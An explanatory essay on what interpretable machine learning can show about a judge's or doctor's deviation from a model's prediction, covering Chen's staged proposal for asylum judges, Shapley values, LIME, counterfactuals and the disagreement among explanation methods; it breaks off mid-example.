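# Explaining a person's deviation from a model's prediction: what interpretable machine learning can and cannot show

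## What is a deviation from a model's prediction, and what would a person want explained?

Machine learning models can predict much of what judges, doctors and loan officers need to know, such as whether a defendant will return to court, a patient has a tumour or a borrower will repay. Other models predict what the judge, doctor or loan officer will decide. A person who sees a prediction may still decide otherwise. Interpretable machine learning, which studies how to make models and their outputs understandable to people, offers ways to explain the disagreement.

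Suppose a model trained on a US immigration judge's earlier cases predicts a 75% chance that she will refuse an asylum claim, but after the hearing she grants it. A real model of this kind, described in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (Dunn, Sagun and colleagues, 2017), predicted US asylum decisions with 80% accuracy on the day a case opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality.

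The 75% is a prediction, meaning the number or class that a model gives for a case. If the judge's screen also read "refuse", that would be a recommendation, meaning an action proposed on the strength of a prediction. Her grant is a deviation, or what some writers call an override, because it is a human decision that differs from the model's prediction or recommendation. Nationality is a feature, meaning a recorded piece of information about a case that a model can use. If the applicant described a prison in detail at the hearing and never contradicted himself, the judge has private information, meaning information that the model lacks. If instead nothing relevant to the case accounts for the grant, and she would have refused the same claim a week earlier, the difference is noise.

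If the model predicts a 75% chance of denial and its probabilities are accurate, the judge will grant asylum in one out of four cases with that prediction. Her deviation in this case is therefore weak evidence that anything went wrong with her or the model.

How easily a person can trace the 75% back to its causes depends on the kind of model. An interpretable model, such as a score sheet that adds up points for four or five features, is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Nobody can do that for a model that combines thousands of small rules, so a separate method has to produce a post hoc explanation, which accounts for the prediction afterwards without simplifying the model.

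Writers use "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Interpretability*, treats them as synonyms and gives two definitions: how well a human can understand the cause of a decision, and how consistently a human can predict the model's result. A person can predict a result without understanding its cause. For example, a judge might learn that the model nearly always predicts refusal for a certain nationality and still have no idea why. Babic and Cohen (2023), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, keep the two words separate. They concede that an interpretable model may be less accurate in medicine and elsewhere, but would rather accept lower accuracy than rely on post hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold".

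### What a person can deviate from

The asylum model predicts a judge's decision. Outcome models instead predict what will happen in a case, so a deviation from one has a different meaning. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examines decisions about whether to jail American defendants before trial or release them. By law, that decision depends on what the judge expects the defendant to do if released, so a judge who departs from an outcome model may simply have made a different forecast. Her private information may even make her forecast better than the model's.

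The judge may also agree with the forecast. Suppose the model gives a defendant a 36% chance of missing a court date. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much, so a judge who releases the defendant might think 36% is exactly right. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this when they note that judges may have broader aims than the algorithm's. They also point out that the data record crimes only for defendants whom judges released, which makes it hard to check what would have happened under any other rule.

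A policy model predicts what a particular person will decide and makes no forecast about the defendant or the applicant. If the decision-maker sees the prediction and deviates from it, her decision is inconsistent with her own record. Noise can cause the inconsistency, but so can a change in the law, a change of mind, or a case unlike any she has had before.

Asylum hearings provide a clear example of that last cause. In *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, Chen and Eagel (2017) found that about 40% of the hearings their model misclassified involved one nationality in a single court in the early 2000s. They attributed this to a major historical event that their features did not cover. A warning to those judges about an inconsistency would have been accurate, but it would not have shown whether their decisions were wrong.

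Agreement with a model's prediction doesn't guarantee good judging either. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues found that the most predictable asylum judges tended to hold fewer hearing sessions before they decided. Some of them may therefore settle on an answer before they know the specifics of the case. But this is only a correlation, and a judge with a run of simple cases would show much the same pattern.

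The remaining comparison is with a model of what a judge's colleagues would decide, so a deviation means that she differs from her peers. American asylum courts assign applicants to judges at random, so a large gap between two judges over many cases is hard to attribute to differences between their applicants. In a single case, however, the judge may know something that her colleagues' records do not contain, and colleagues can also share a mistake.

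People may not welcome having their decisions compared with a model's predictions. *(De)Noise* (2024), a study of inconsistency between human decision-makers, cites findings by Daniel Kahneman and others that people vastly underestimate how inconsistent human decisions are. It therefore predicts that many will discount feedback about their own inconsistency, because the feedback is negative and contradicts what they believe about themselves.

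These comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same decision. The judge who grants asylum despite a predicted 75% chance that she would refuse it may be doing what most of her colleagues would do. An outcome model is hard to build for asylum because the court's file does not show what would have happened if a refused applicant had stayed or a successful one had been sent home.

### Chen's staged proposal

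Daniel Chen, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics and a co-author of both asylum papers, has built a proposal around the judge's own record. He sets it out at greatest length in the slides *Can AI Improve Asylum Decision-Making?*, which list nine stages. It starts from a simple picture of a decision:

y = f(X) + ε

Here y is the decision, X is the legally relevant features of the case, and ε is the part of the decision those features don't explain. Chen uses W for everything that should not matter, such as race, gender, the weather, the judge's lunchtime or the preceding case. On this account, justice requires that neither y nor the spread of ε depend on W. A judge who is equally generous on average to two groups, but far more erratic with one of them, violates the condition on ε.

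According to Chen, W matters a good deal in practice. Judges refuse asylum more often when the weather is too hot or too cold, grant it more often before lunch than after, and are more lenient the day after their football team wins. He attributes up to 5% of decisions to the gambler's fallacy, the tendency to expect a streak to break, which makes a judge who has just granted several claims more likely to refuse the next.

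In the first stage, the predicted self, Chen fits a model to a judge's previous decisions using X alone, and the judge sees its prediction for the new case, perhaps as a form already filled in. X does not include today's heat, so the heat cannot affect the prediction. If the heat sways the judge, her decision will differ from the prediction. Chen expects that seeing the prediction will make her more consistent across similar cases, and that having to depart from a default will make her deliberate. He also expects a judge who wants to think well of herself to care how she compares with her past conduct, a self-image motive he takes from the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole.

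Leaving W out of the model does not remove its influence from the data. If a judge has for years been harsh towards applicants of one race, and race correlates with nationality, a model that uses nationality will reproduce some of that harshness. Her predicted decisions will then follow the old pattern, and a fairer decision will appear as a deviation. Someone must also decide which features count as legally relevant. Nationality is hard to exclude because it bears on the danger an applicant faces at home.

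In the second stage, another model uses all the available features, X and W, to predict which deviations are likely to be errors. If it flags a deviation, the judge gets a nudge to "be more attentive" or to take more time. A judge who refuses a claim on a hot afternoon, just after a run of grants, might get one. Chen prefers a nudge to a checklist because it takes up less attention and leaves the judge more energy for novel and complex cases. He appeals to self-improvement as the motive. He doesn't specify what counts as an error at this point, though elsewhere in the slides he uses reversal by a higher court as a measure of how judges perform.

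At the third stage, the judge may ask why her deviation might lead to a mistake, and Chen calls for interpretable machine learning to answer her. He classifies this as self-understanding. The judge gets the explanation only if she asks for it, because Chen holds that people respond better to feedback when they control its timing, citing West and Thorson (2018).

The next stage is a dialogue in which the system can ask the judge why she deviates and learn from her answer. Chen grants that she may have reliable private information that the system lacks, in which case it would mislead her instead of correcting her. In the fifth stage, she can also look up what the model predicts a particular colleague would do, or see the spread of her peers' predicted decisions without names. In the later stages, experts help train novices, litigants get their own tool, and the answers from the dialogue feed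 a recommender system that Chen would refine through controlled comparisons.

The published versions number this differently. *Incremental AI* (Chen, 2023) has four stages, and *A Better Way to Onboard AI* (Babic, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier article for managers, has four phases.

| What the system does | Chen's slides | Chen, *Incremental AI* | Babic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
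| Saves work and gives a starting point | Stage 1, predicted self | Stage 1, support tool | Phase 1, assistant |
| Flags a decision | Stage 2, if a model predicts an error | Stage 2, if the choice is inconsistent with earlier ones | Phase 2, if the choice is inconsistent with earlier ones |
| Explains or coaches | Stage 3, reasons on request | Stage 3, feedback on outcomes and patterns | Phase 3, personal feedback, for example monthly |
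| Learns from the person | Stage 4, dialogue | No separate stage | Phase 4, teammate |
| Brings in colleagues | Stage 5 | Stage 4, community of experts | Phase 4, teammate |

The second row includes a change of substance that is easy to miss. In the slides, the system alerts the judge when a model predicts that she is wrong, but in the published versions it alerts her when she departs from her own usual decisions. The second claim is weaker and much easier to support. BusinessDay's *A Better Way to Onboard AI*, the condensed text of the managers' article, recommends such flags for high-volume work, where people get tired or distracted, and adds that the AI is not always right.

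Chen objects to the usual design, in which a system recommends the optimal decision, mostly because of how judges respond to it. In *Incremental AI* he cites a study of judges who received decision support. The algorithm on its own would have reduced disparities, but the judges paid attention to it selectively, and disparities grew. He argues that judges are moral decision-makers, for whom a decision is right or wrong and reflects on the person who made it, and that a tool should work with that motive. He also expects that a judge who has got used to help with her forms will more easily accept a system that points out her inconsistencies.

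This argument about motivation is reasonable, but it is not yet evidence that the stages work. A judge can heed a prediction of her own decision only when it suits her, just as she can with a recommendation, and the resistance that *(De)Noise* anticipates would apply particularly to the choice monitor. The proofs of concept in Chen's slides include related tools, such as a one-page report on the causes of court delays. The managers' article said in 2020 that its authors knew of no organization that had adopted the final phase.

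Chen hopes that a form filled in with the judge's likely decision will make her think harder whenever she departs from it. But the form may equally make her depart from that decision less often, including when she should. Schwartz (2026), a judge, warns in *The art of judging in the era of AI* of "discretion flattening", in which persuasive AI analysis leaves less room for independent judgment.

### What the judge might ask

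The judge in the earlier example granted asylum although the model had given refusal a 75% probability. She could ask why the model predicted refusal. That question is about the model and its features, and either an interpretable model or a post hoc method could help answer it.

She could ask why she decided differently from what her record suggested. The model can compare this case with her earlier ones and, if it has data on W, show that she had just refused six claims in a row. But it has no record of the testimony that persuaded her, which is why Chen wants the system to ask her. Her own account is also incomplete, since few people notice that a streak or the weather has influenced them.

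Or she could ask why the grant may be a mistake, as Chen invites her to do in the third stage. To answer that, a system needs a standard of correctness from outside her past decisions and her colleagues' habits, such as the law or an appeal court's ruling. A designer can easily miss this and explain the model's prediction instead, for example by showing her that the applicant's nationality and lack of a lawyer pushed it towards refusal. That explanation could describe the calculation accurately without giving her any reason to think that this applicant should be refused.

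## How is a prediction explained, and how truthfully does the explanation describe the model?

The judge who wants to know why a model gave refusal a 75% probability is asking how the model calculated that number. She can read the calculation directly if the model is interpretable, but a post hoc explanation may not match what the model did.

### Models that a person can follow

A point score is the simplest interpretable model. Suppose a court's score sheet for predicting missed court dates gives two points for a missed date in the past two years, one for a pending charge and one for being under 25. A table converts a total of four points into a 36% chance of missing a date. A judge can add up the points by hand and see how the result would change without the pending charge.

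A rule list is a series of if-then statements in a fixed order, and the first statement that fits the case determines the prediction. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value, and g₁ might be a curve showing how risk changes with age. If every curve is a straight line, the model is linear, and each feature contributes a weight times its value.

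Even these models can be hard to follow. Many models that predict probabilities add up their terms on the scale of the logarithm of the odds. Adding half a unit on that scale raises a 50% chance to 62%, but a 90% chance only to 94%. Babic and Cohen note that calling such a model interpretable assumes the user understands quite a lot of statistics. Length can also make a model harder to follow. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, distinguishes models that a person can take in all at once from those, such as long rule lists, that she can only inspect piece by piece.

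### Dividing a prediction among the features

Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the prediction. The best-known version uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a payoff among the players in a cooperative game. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction for this case and the average prediction.

To compute the shares, a program treats some features as known and the rest as unknown. It fills in the unknown ones with values from other cases, runs the model on each combination and averages the outputs. That average is v(S), where S is the set of known features. The program then makes one more feature known and records how far the average moves. The size of the move can depend on which features were already known, so the program repeats the step for every possible set and takes a weighted average:

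φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and n is the total number of features. The factorial fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose the asylum model used only nationality and whether the applicant has a lawyer, and predicted a 40% chance of refusal on average. The average prediction is 55% if only this applicant's nationality is known and 45% if only his lack of a lawyer is known. With both known, the prediction is 75%. Nationality therefore adds 15 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5 points. The lack of a lawyer adds either 5 points or 20, so its value is 12.5. The two values add up to the 35-point difference between the average prediction and this applicant's.

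*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) lists this exact sum as one of the method's desirable properties. The method also gives equal values to two features that contribute equally in every combination, and zero to a feature that never changes the prediction. No other additive method has all these properties.

In a linear model, the formula becomes much simpler. If the program fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, then revealing feature i always moves the average by the same amount. The Shapley value is then the feature's weight times its distance from the average:

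φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Suppose the model adds 0.06 to the predicted risk for each missed court date, and defendants have missed one date on average. A defendant who has missed three gets 0.06 × (3 − 1) = 0.12 for this feature. A defendant who has missed one gets zero, although the model added 0.06 for his missed date. A judge could easily misread that zero as meaning that the model did not use his record.

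*Feature Importance* (2023) argues that a Shapley value has no clear meaning in itself, and that its axioms were meant for players in a game. This objection is weaker for linear models, where the value is a weight times a distance, than for the asylum example, where the 22.5 points are an average of two different effects.

The number of sets doubles with every added feature. Seven features have 128 sets and twenty have more than a million, so software usually uses only a sample of the sets. The most popular package, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), had about 6 million downloads in 30 days, according to *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023). Researchers can also apply SHAP to the difference between two models, as *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* did with two neural networks.

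### A feature that the model never used

Suppose a model uses only feature A, but the data also contain feature B, an exact copy of A. For one case, the prediction is 0.20 above average. The share of this difference attributed to B depends on how the explanation program fills in unknown features.

If the program draws the unknown values at random from all other cases, knowing B doesn't change the average prediction, because the model uses only A and A still varies at random. The program may instead draw only from cases that match the known features. Knowing B then fixes A as well, so the average prediction rises by the full 0.20.

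| Source of the unknown values | Change with only A known | Change with only B known | Change with both known | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other cases, at random | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Cases that match the known features | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the second row, whichever feature comes first adds 0.20 and the other adds nothing. The explanation would therefore credit each with half of the increase, 0.10, even though the model never used B. If A is the applicant's nationality and B is the interpreter's language, a judge who thinks that language should not count might mentally subtract 0.10 from the prediction, but the language had no effect on it.

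*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the same effect in a linear model, where a feature with a weight of zero gets as much credit as the correlated feature that the model does use. The paper calls this unnatural but also describes a use for it. If B is race and A is a neighbourhood that almost perfectly reveals race, people can see from the 0.10 that the predictions track race even though the model has no race feature. Zerilli similarly concedes that, for a model that uses criminal history and age, an explanation that cites race would be somewhat misleading about the calculation but still valuable if it predicted the model's scores.

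Both conventions are defensible, but they measure different things. The random draw shows which features the model's calculation uses, while the matched draw also gives credit to unused features that carry the same information as the used ones. Someone who sees only the bar chart can't tell which convention produced it.

The matched draw can also run short of data, because few past cases may match on several features at once. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that this version is highly sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive attributions.

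*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists another method, which fills in the unknown values according to the causal relations between features. If nationality (A) determines the interpreter's language (B), setting the language leaves nationality unchanged, so B gets no credit. If B caused A, each would again get 0.10. But this method requires knowing the direction of causation, which we can't learn from the model.

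A program could avoid the choice by reporting one share of 0.20 for A and B together, which is correct under either row of the table. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes attributions to groups of features for this kind of reason. It proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. Grouping makes the explanation less specific, however, since the judge no longer learns that the model used nationality and not language.

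### Approximations, changes and comparisons

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates a complex model in the neighbourhood of one case. The program makes many altered copies of the case and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. The weights of the simple model are the explanation. Babic and Cohen give the formula that the method's inventors, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, used:

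ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

In this formula, f is the complex model, g is a candidate from the class G of simple models, and πₓ(z) measures how close an altered copy z is to the original case x. The simple model works on z′, a simplified description of the copy, such as a list of which words are present. Ω(g) is a penalty for the simple model's complexity. LIME thus picks the simple model that best matches f near x without becoming complicated. The designer decides what counts as near and how large the penalty is, and different choices can produce different explanations.

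Babic and Cohen use an invented law school to show how an explanation can mislead. The school admits students based on their college grades and their score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. A neural network draws a curved boundary between admission and rejection, and a straight line matches it closely for scores around 165. For a student with a score of 175, the same line puts the minimum grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. LIME would fit a new line for that student, which might match the network much better, but she would still need to know how far from her own numbers it holds.

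LIME can also expose a plain mistake in a model. Zerilli recounts how Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a model that told wolves from huskies, and found that the model relied on snow in the background. The explanation didn't have to describe the whole network to reveal this flaw.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the case that would change the prediction. Formally, a program looks for the case x′ closest to x for which the model gives a different result:

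minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) falling below the threshold

For the asylum applicant, the result might be that the model would have predicted a 48% chance of refusal if he had had a lawyer. Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the entry and rerunning the model. However, many changes may be about equally small, and the choice among them depends on the designer's measure of distance, d. A loan applicant might learn that £3,000 more income would have been enough, when two fewer credit cards would also have been enough. Some changes, such as being ten years younger, don't help someone who wants a different result. And if A is a copy of B, changing A alone creates a case unlike any in the model's training data.

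A program can also explain a prediction by showing similar past cases. In Zerilli's example, a network classifies a tumour as malignant, and the explanation points to similar malignant tumours in its training data. Doctors similarly cite case studies to justify treatments. But the resemblance a doctor sees may not be the one the network used. Two scans could look alike to her because the tumours have similar shapes, while the network grouped them because they came from the same scanner.

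### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can write a rationale in ordinary sentences, which judges and doctors would find the easiest explanation to read. But while a Shapley value is at least computed from the model by a fixed formula, a rationale is more generated text. The model can write a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected its answer.

Researchers can test a rationale by changing the case. If a model recommends refusing a loan "because of the missed payments", they can delete the missed payments and run it again. If the answer stays the same, the stated reason was not necessary for it. They can also add an irrelevant detail, such as a note about what a colleague thinks, and check whether the note changes the answer but goes unmentioned in the rationale.

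*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* tests a related ability. It has GPT models score how much each piece of a medical text contributed to a classification, then compares these scores with those from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, by perturbing the pieces of text that each method singled out and measuring how the predicted probability changes. The GPT models consistently and sensibly defined importance as the change in predicted probability, but their scores were unreliable, and they often gave negative scores to text that had raised the probability.

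That result shows that a language model can describe the right procedure for finding which inputs mattered to a classifier and still get the answer backwards. A sensible-sounding rationale therefore can't replace changing the input and running the model again. Because the result concerns the scoring of a classifier's inputs, it doesn't show how often language models misreport the reasons for their own answers.

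### When explanations of the same prediction disagree

By 2022, data scientists had many attribution methods to choose from. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

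The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. Three stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features.

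They then applied six methods to four datasets. Two methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, work by altering the inputs, and the other four use the model's gradient, which is the rate at which its output changes as an input changes. The datasets were:

- COMPAS, with seven features of 4,937 defendants. The models learned to reproduce the high or low risk label that the commercial COMPAS algorithm had given each person.
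- German Credit, with twenty features of 1,000 loan applicants.
- AG News, with 127,600 sentences from news articles.
- ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They ran the explanation methods on images from a related collection, PASCAL VOC.

They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on the first two datasets. They used a recurrent neural network for the text and an existing image classifier for the photographs.

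The methods disagreed widely. For the neural network on COMPAS, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For the news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top features in the same position. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel. The methods tended to disagree at least as much about the neural network as about the simpler logistic regression.

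Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's weight, while the Shapley value is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. A feature with a large weight and an average value therefore ranks first by gradient and last by Shapley value, and both results are correct. The same distinction probably explains a pattern in the study. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, and both also account for the size of the input. Agreement between the two pairs was poor.

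Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. When participants explained their choices, a third of the answers cited a method's theory or publication date, and about another third cited intuition. Intuition is a poor guide, because an accurate explanation of a biased or faulty model should look wrong. Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The often-quoted finding that 86% had no principled method is based on these fourteen people.

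Schwarzschild and colleagues responded by adding a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between two gradient-based explanation methods. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the two methods' agreement on the relative order of features rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

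This helps if the method pushes the model towards simplicity. Schwarzschild and colleagues suspect it does, because the two gradient methods agree when a model is close to linear. But it does not establish which explanation of the original model was right. Agreement is also weak evidence of truth, because two methods can share a mistake. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus does not in itself make a model more interpretable.

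### The impossibility theorem

Later work moved from counting disagreements to proving what attributions cannot reveal. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) treats an attribution as evidence for a hypothesis about the model, for example that a higher income would lower a bank customer's predicted risk of default. It proves that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring whether such a hypothesis is true.

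The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a "moderately rich" class, roughly one whose models can take many different shapes, as neural networks easily can.

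Even a complete attribution method can fail to show a customer whether earning slightly more would reduce his predicted risk of default. Suppose a model uses only income, its average prediction is 0.50 and its prediction for him is 0.70. Any complete method must then give income an attribution of 0.20. But the model's curve could be either falling or rising at his income, and only if it is falling would earning slightly more reduce his predicted risk. The attribution can be 0.20 in both cases, because both curves can have the same average and give him the same prediction.

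If he knew that the model was linear and that he earned less than average, he could infer from an attribution of 0.20 that the weight on income is negative, so a higher income would lower the predicted risk. Attributions can therefore still be useful for some models. For neural networks, the theorem shows that SHAP is not guaranteed to succeed, not that it always fails. The attributions still add up as they should. The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear, though other methods may have faults of their own.

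The bank can still answer the customer's question directly by entering a higher income and seeing what the model predicts. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that brute-force querying of this kind can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. This may be the theorem's most practical lesson for a judge or doctor. If she wants to know whether the model would change its prediction without one item in the file, software that lets her remove the item is more useful than a chart of attributions.

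### Equally accurate models with different reasons

An explanation can describe one model perfectly and still depend on which model training happened to produce. In the copied-feature example, a second model could use B and ignore A, and a third could use half of each. All three would always make the same prediction, so they would be equally accurate. A truthful explanation would name A for the first model, B for the second and both for the third.

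Such differences matter once the recorded language no longer matches nationality exactly. If the court changes how it records the interpreter's language, the model that uses language starts to make errors, while the model that uses nationality predicts as before. No one could have detected this problem from the old data, because language and nationality matched in every case.

Routine retraining may also shift a model's reliance from feature A to feature B. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (when one is nearly a linear function of others). It likens ranking such a pair to a coin flip. A ranking faithful to the original model puts A above B, while one faithful to the retrained model puts B above A. A ranking that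 stays the same must misdescribe one of the models or leave A and B tied. The proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over a collection of models. The average is more stable, but it explains the collection, and that explanation may differ from an explanation of the model that made the person's prediction.

Models can also differ when no feature is a copy of another. Krishna and colleagues trained four models on COMPAS. The logistic regression and the neural network both had an accuracy of 0.84, and the other two had 0.83 and 0.82. The four models combine the features in very different ways, but accuracy gives almost no reason to choose among them. The explanation for why a defendant counts as high risk might therefore differ between the logistic regression and the random forest.

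### An attribution is not a cause in the world

Even a perfect explanation of a model describes only the model, not what causes the outcomes it predicts. In a well-known medical example, which Zerilli discusses, a system predicted that asthma patients were more likely to recover from pneumonia. They did better because hospitals treated them more aggressively, not because asthma protected them. An attribution that showed asthma lowering the predicted risk would describe the model correctly, but a doctor who treated an asthmatic patient less because of it would put the patient in danger.

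A model can also depend on a feature that has no relationship with the outcome. Suppose body weight predicts an illness, and a clinic weighs its patients fully dressed. The weight of their clothes has nothing to do with the illness, but a good model will subtract it from the reading on the scales. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it helps the model remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations all assign importance to suppressor variables, and treats this as a failing.

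Whether it is a failing depends on what the explanation is meant to show. The model uses the weight of the clothes, and its predictions would get worse without it, so an explanation of how the model works should include it. But a large attribution does not mean that heavy clothes are a sign of illness, and an ordinary bar chart does little to prevent readers from drawing that conclusion.

Counterfactual explanations can lead to a similar mistake. If the model would predict a lower chance of refusal for an applicant with a lawyer, hiring one would not necessarily improve his chances by that amount. Lawyers may take mostly strong claims, in which case part of the difference comes from the strength of the claims.

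Interpretable models have this problem too. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish a model that nobody can understand from one whose rules are clear but defy intuition. A doctor can easily read "asthma: minus two points" on a score sheet, but to decide whether to trust it, she needs to know where the data came from and how the hospital treated its asthma patients. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including options they considered and rejected.

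### The dispute over post hoc explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones. Babic and Cohen build on her argument. They describe a post hoc explanation as a separate, simpler model that imitates the original. Unless the imitation is perfect, in which case nobody would need the original, the simpler model gives a different result in some cases.

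Babic and Cohen compare the explaining program to a court clerk. A prisoner asks the clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions and sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner hasn't, so the clerk gives that as the reason. The pattern is real, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, the clerk would have found that pattern in the same way.

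They call such explanations "insincere-by-design", though they say they do not mean to treat an algorithm as a person. Their evidence is that two applicants to the invented law school can receive contradictory explanations. The line that explains each applicant's rejection would admit the other applicant.

This last argument is weaker than the comparison with the clerk. A curve's slope changes from point to point, so two applicants can get different straight-line approximations that are each accurate for cases close to theirs. A network may really respond more to test scores for one applicant and to grades for another. The two explanations contradict each other only if the school presents each line as a general rule. The clerk's case also differs from LIME's, because he has only the morning's decisions to work from, while LIME can run the model on as many altered cases as it needs.

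Babic and Cohen discuss a different objection from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who holds that a rejected loan applicant is owed a legitimate justification, such as a low credit score, even if it isn't the factor that produced the decision. They reply with the example of a man whose date says she is turning him down because he is under six feet tall, and who later sees her with someone shorter. Height was a permissible reason, but he wanted to know her actual reason. The reply is convincing for the judge in the asylum example, who wants to find out whether the model has taken account of something she knows. She couldn't learn that from a merely permissible reason.

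Zerilli defends incomplete explanations on other grounds. People accept them from one another all the time. A town council that bans tall buildings gives two or three reasons that influenced its members, and nobody expects an account of what happened in their brains. He argues that a brief explanation is often enough to assess whether a decision was justified, as long as it lets people predict the system's output for other inputs significantly better than chance. He cites a risk assessment tool with 137 variables whose results researchers could predict from just age and number of previous convictions.

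He also says that brief explanations fall short when many features contribute about equally, because any list short enough to be brief leaves out too much to predict the model's behavior. A correlation that nobody can explain, or a malfunction, also calls for deeper investigation.

Both sides can test explanations against Zerilli's condition. The straight line in the law school example fails for the student with an LSAT score of 175, because it predicts that the network would admit her with grades that the network rejects. Zerilli would have to agree with Babic and Cohen that this explanation is a bad one. The snow explanation for the wolf photographs passes if adding snow to a picture of a husky makes the network classify it as a wolf. The remaining disagreement is about how often explanations pass and who is harmed when one fails. The condition's standard, significantly better than chance,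 is low when a person's liberty depends on the result.

The case for interpretable models also depends on how much less accurate they are. In Babic and Cohen's invented data, the linear model makes nine mistakes in 150 cases and the neural network makes six. Simple models compared better in Krishna and colleagues' tests on data about real people. Logistic regression matched the neural network on COMPAS, and on German Credit its accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.70 for the network and 0.75 for the random forest. The German Credit test set had only 200 people, so a difference of 0.01 is two applicants, and neither dataset has many features. These results can't be assumed to hold for photographs and long texts, where a single pixel or word means little by itself.

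A court or bank should try an interpretable model before it buys a complex one if the bail or loan decision rests on a short list of recorded facts. A radiologist may have no interpretable model of comparable accuracy, but she can still ask for a complex model's output on an altered scan and give more weight to an explanation that has correctly predicted such outputs before.

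## How can the gap between the person and the model be explained?

A chart of feature attributions can show a judge why an outcome model gave a defendant a 36% chance of missing his court date. If she puts the chance at 65%, the chart doesn't explain her estimate. It shows that his past missed hearings raised the model's prediction, but not whether she gave them more weight than the model did.

To explain the difference, a program also needs a description of how she makes her estimates. A policy model trained on her earlier estimates can provide part of that description.

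### Splitting the gap in two

Call the judge's own estimate h, the outcome model's prediction m, and the policy model's prediction of her estimate p. Then:

h − m = (p − m) + (h − p)

The equation holds for any p, since p cancels out. The first bracket is the systematic part of the gap, the difference between her usual judgment of such a file and the outcome model's prediction. The second bracket is the difference between her usual judgment and her judgment this time.

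In this invented example, both models predict 0.30 on average:

| | Outcome model | Judge's policy model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Past missed hearings | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Has a job | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Out-of-state address | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| Prediction for this defendant | 0.36 | 0.50 | +0.14 |

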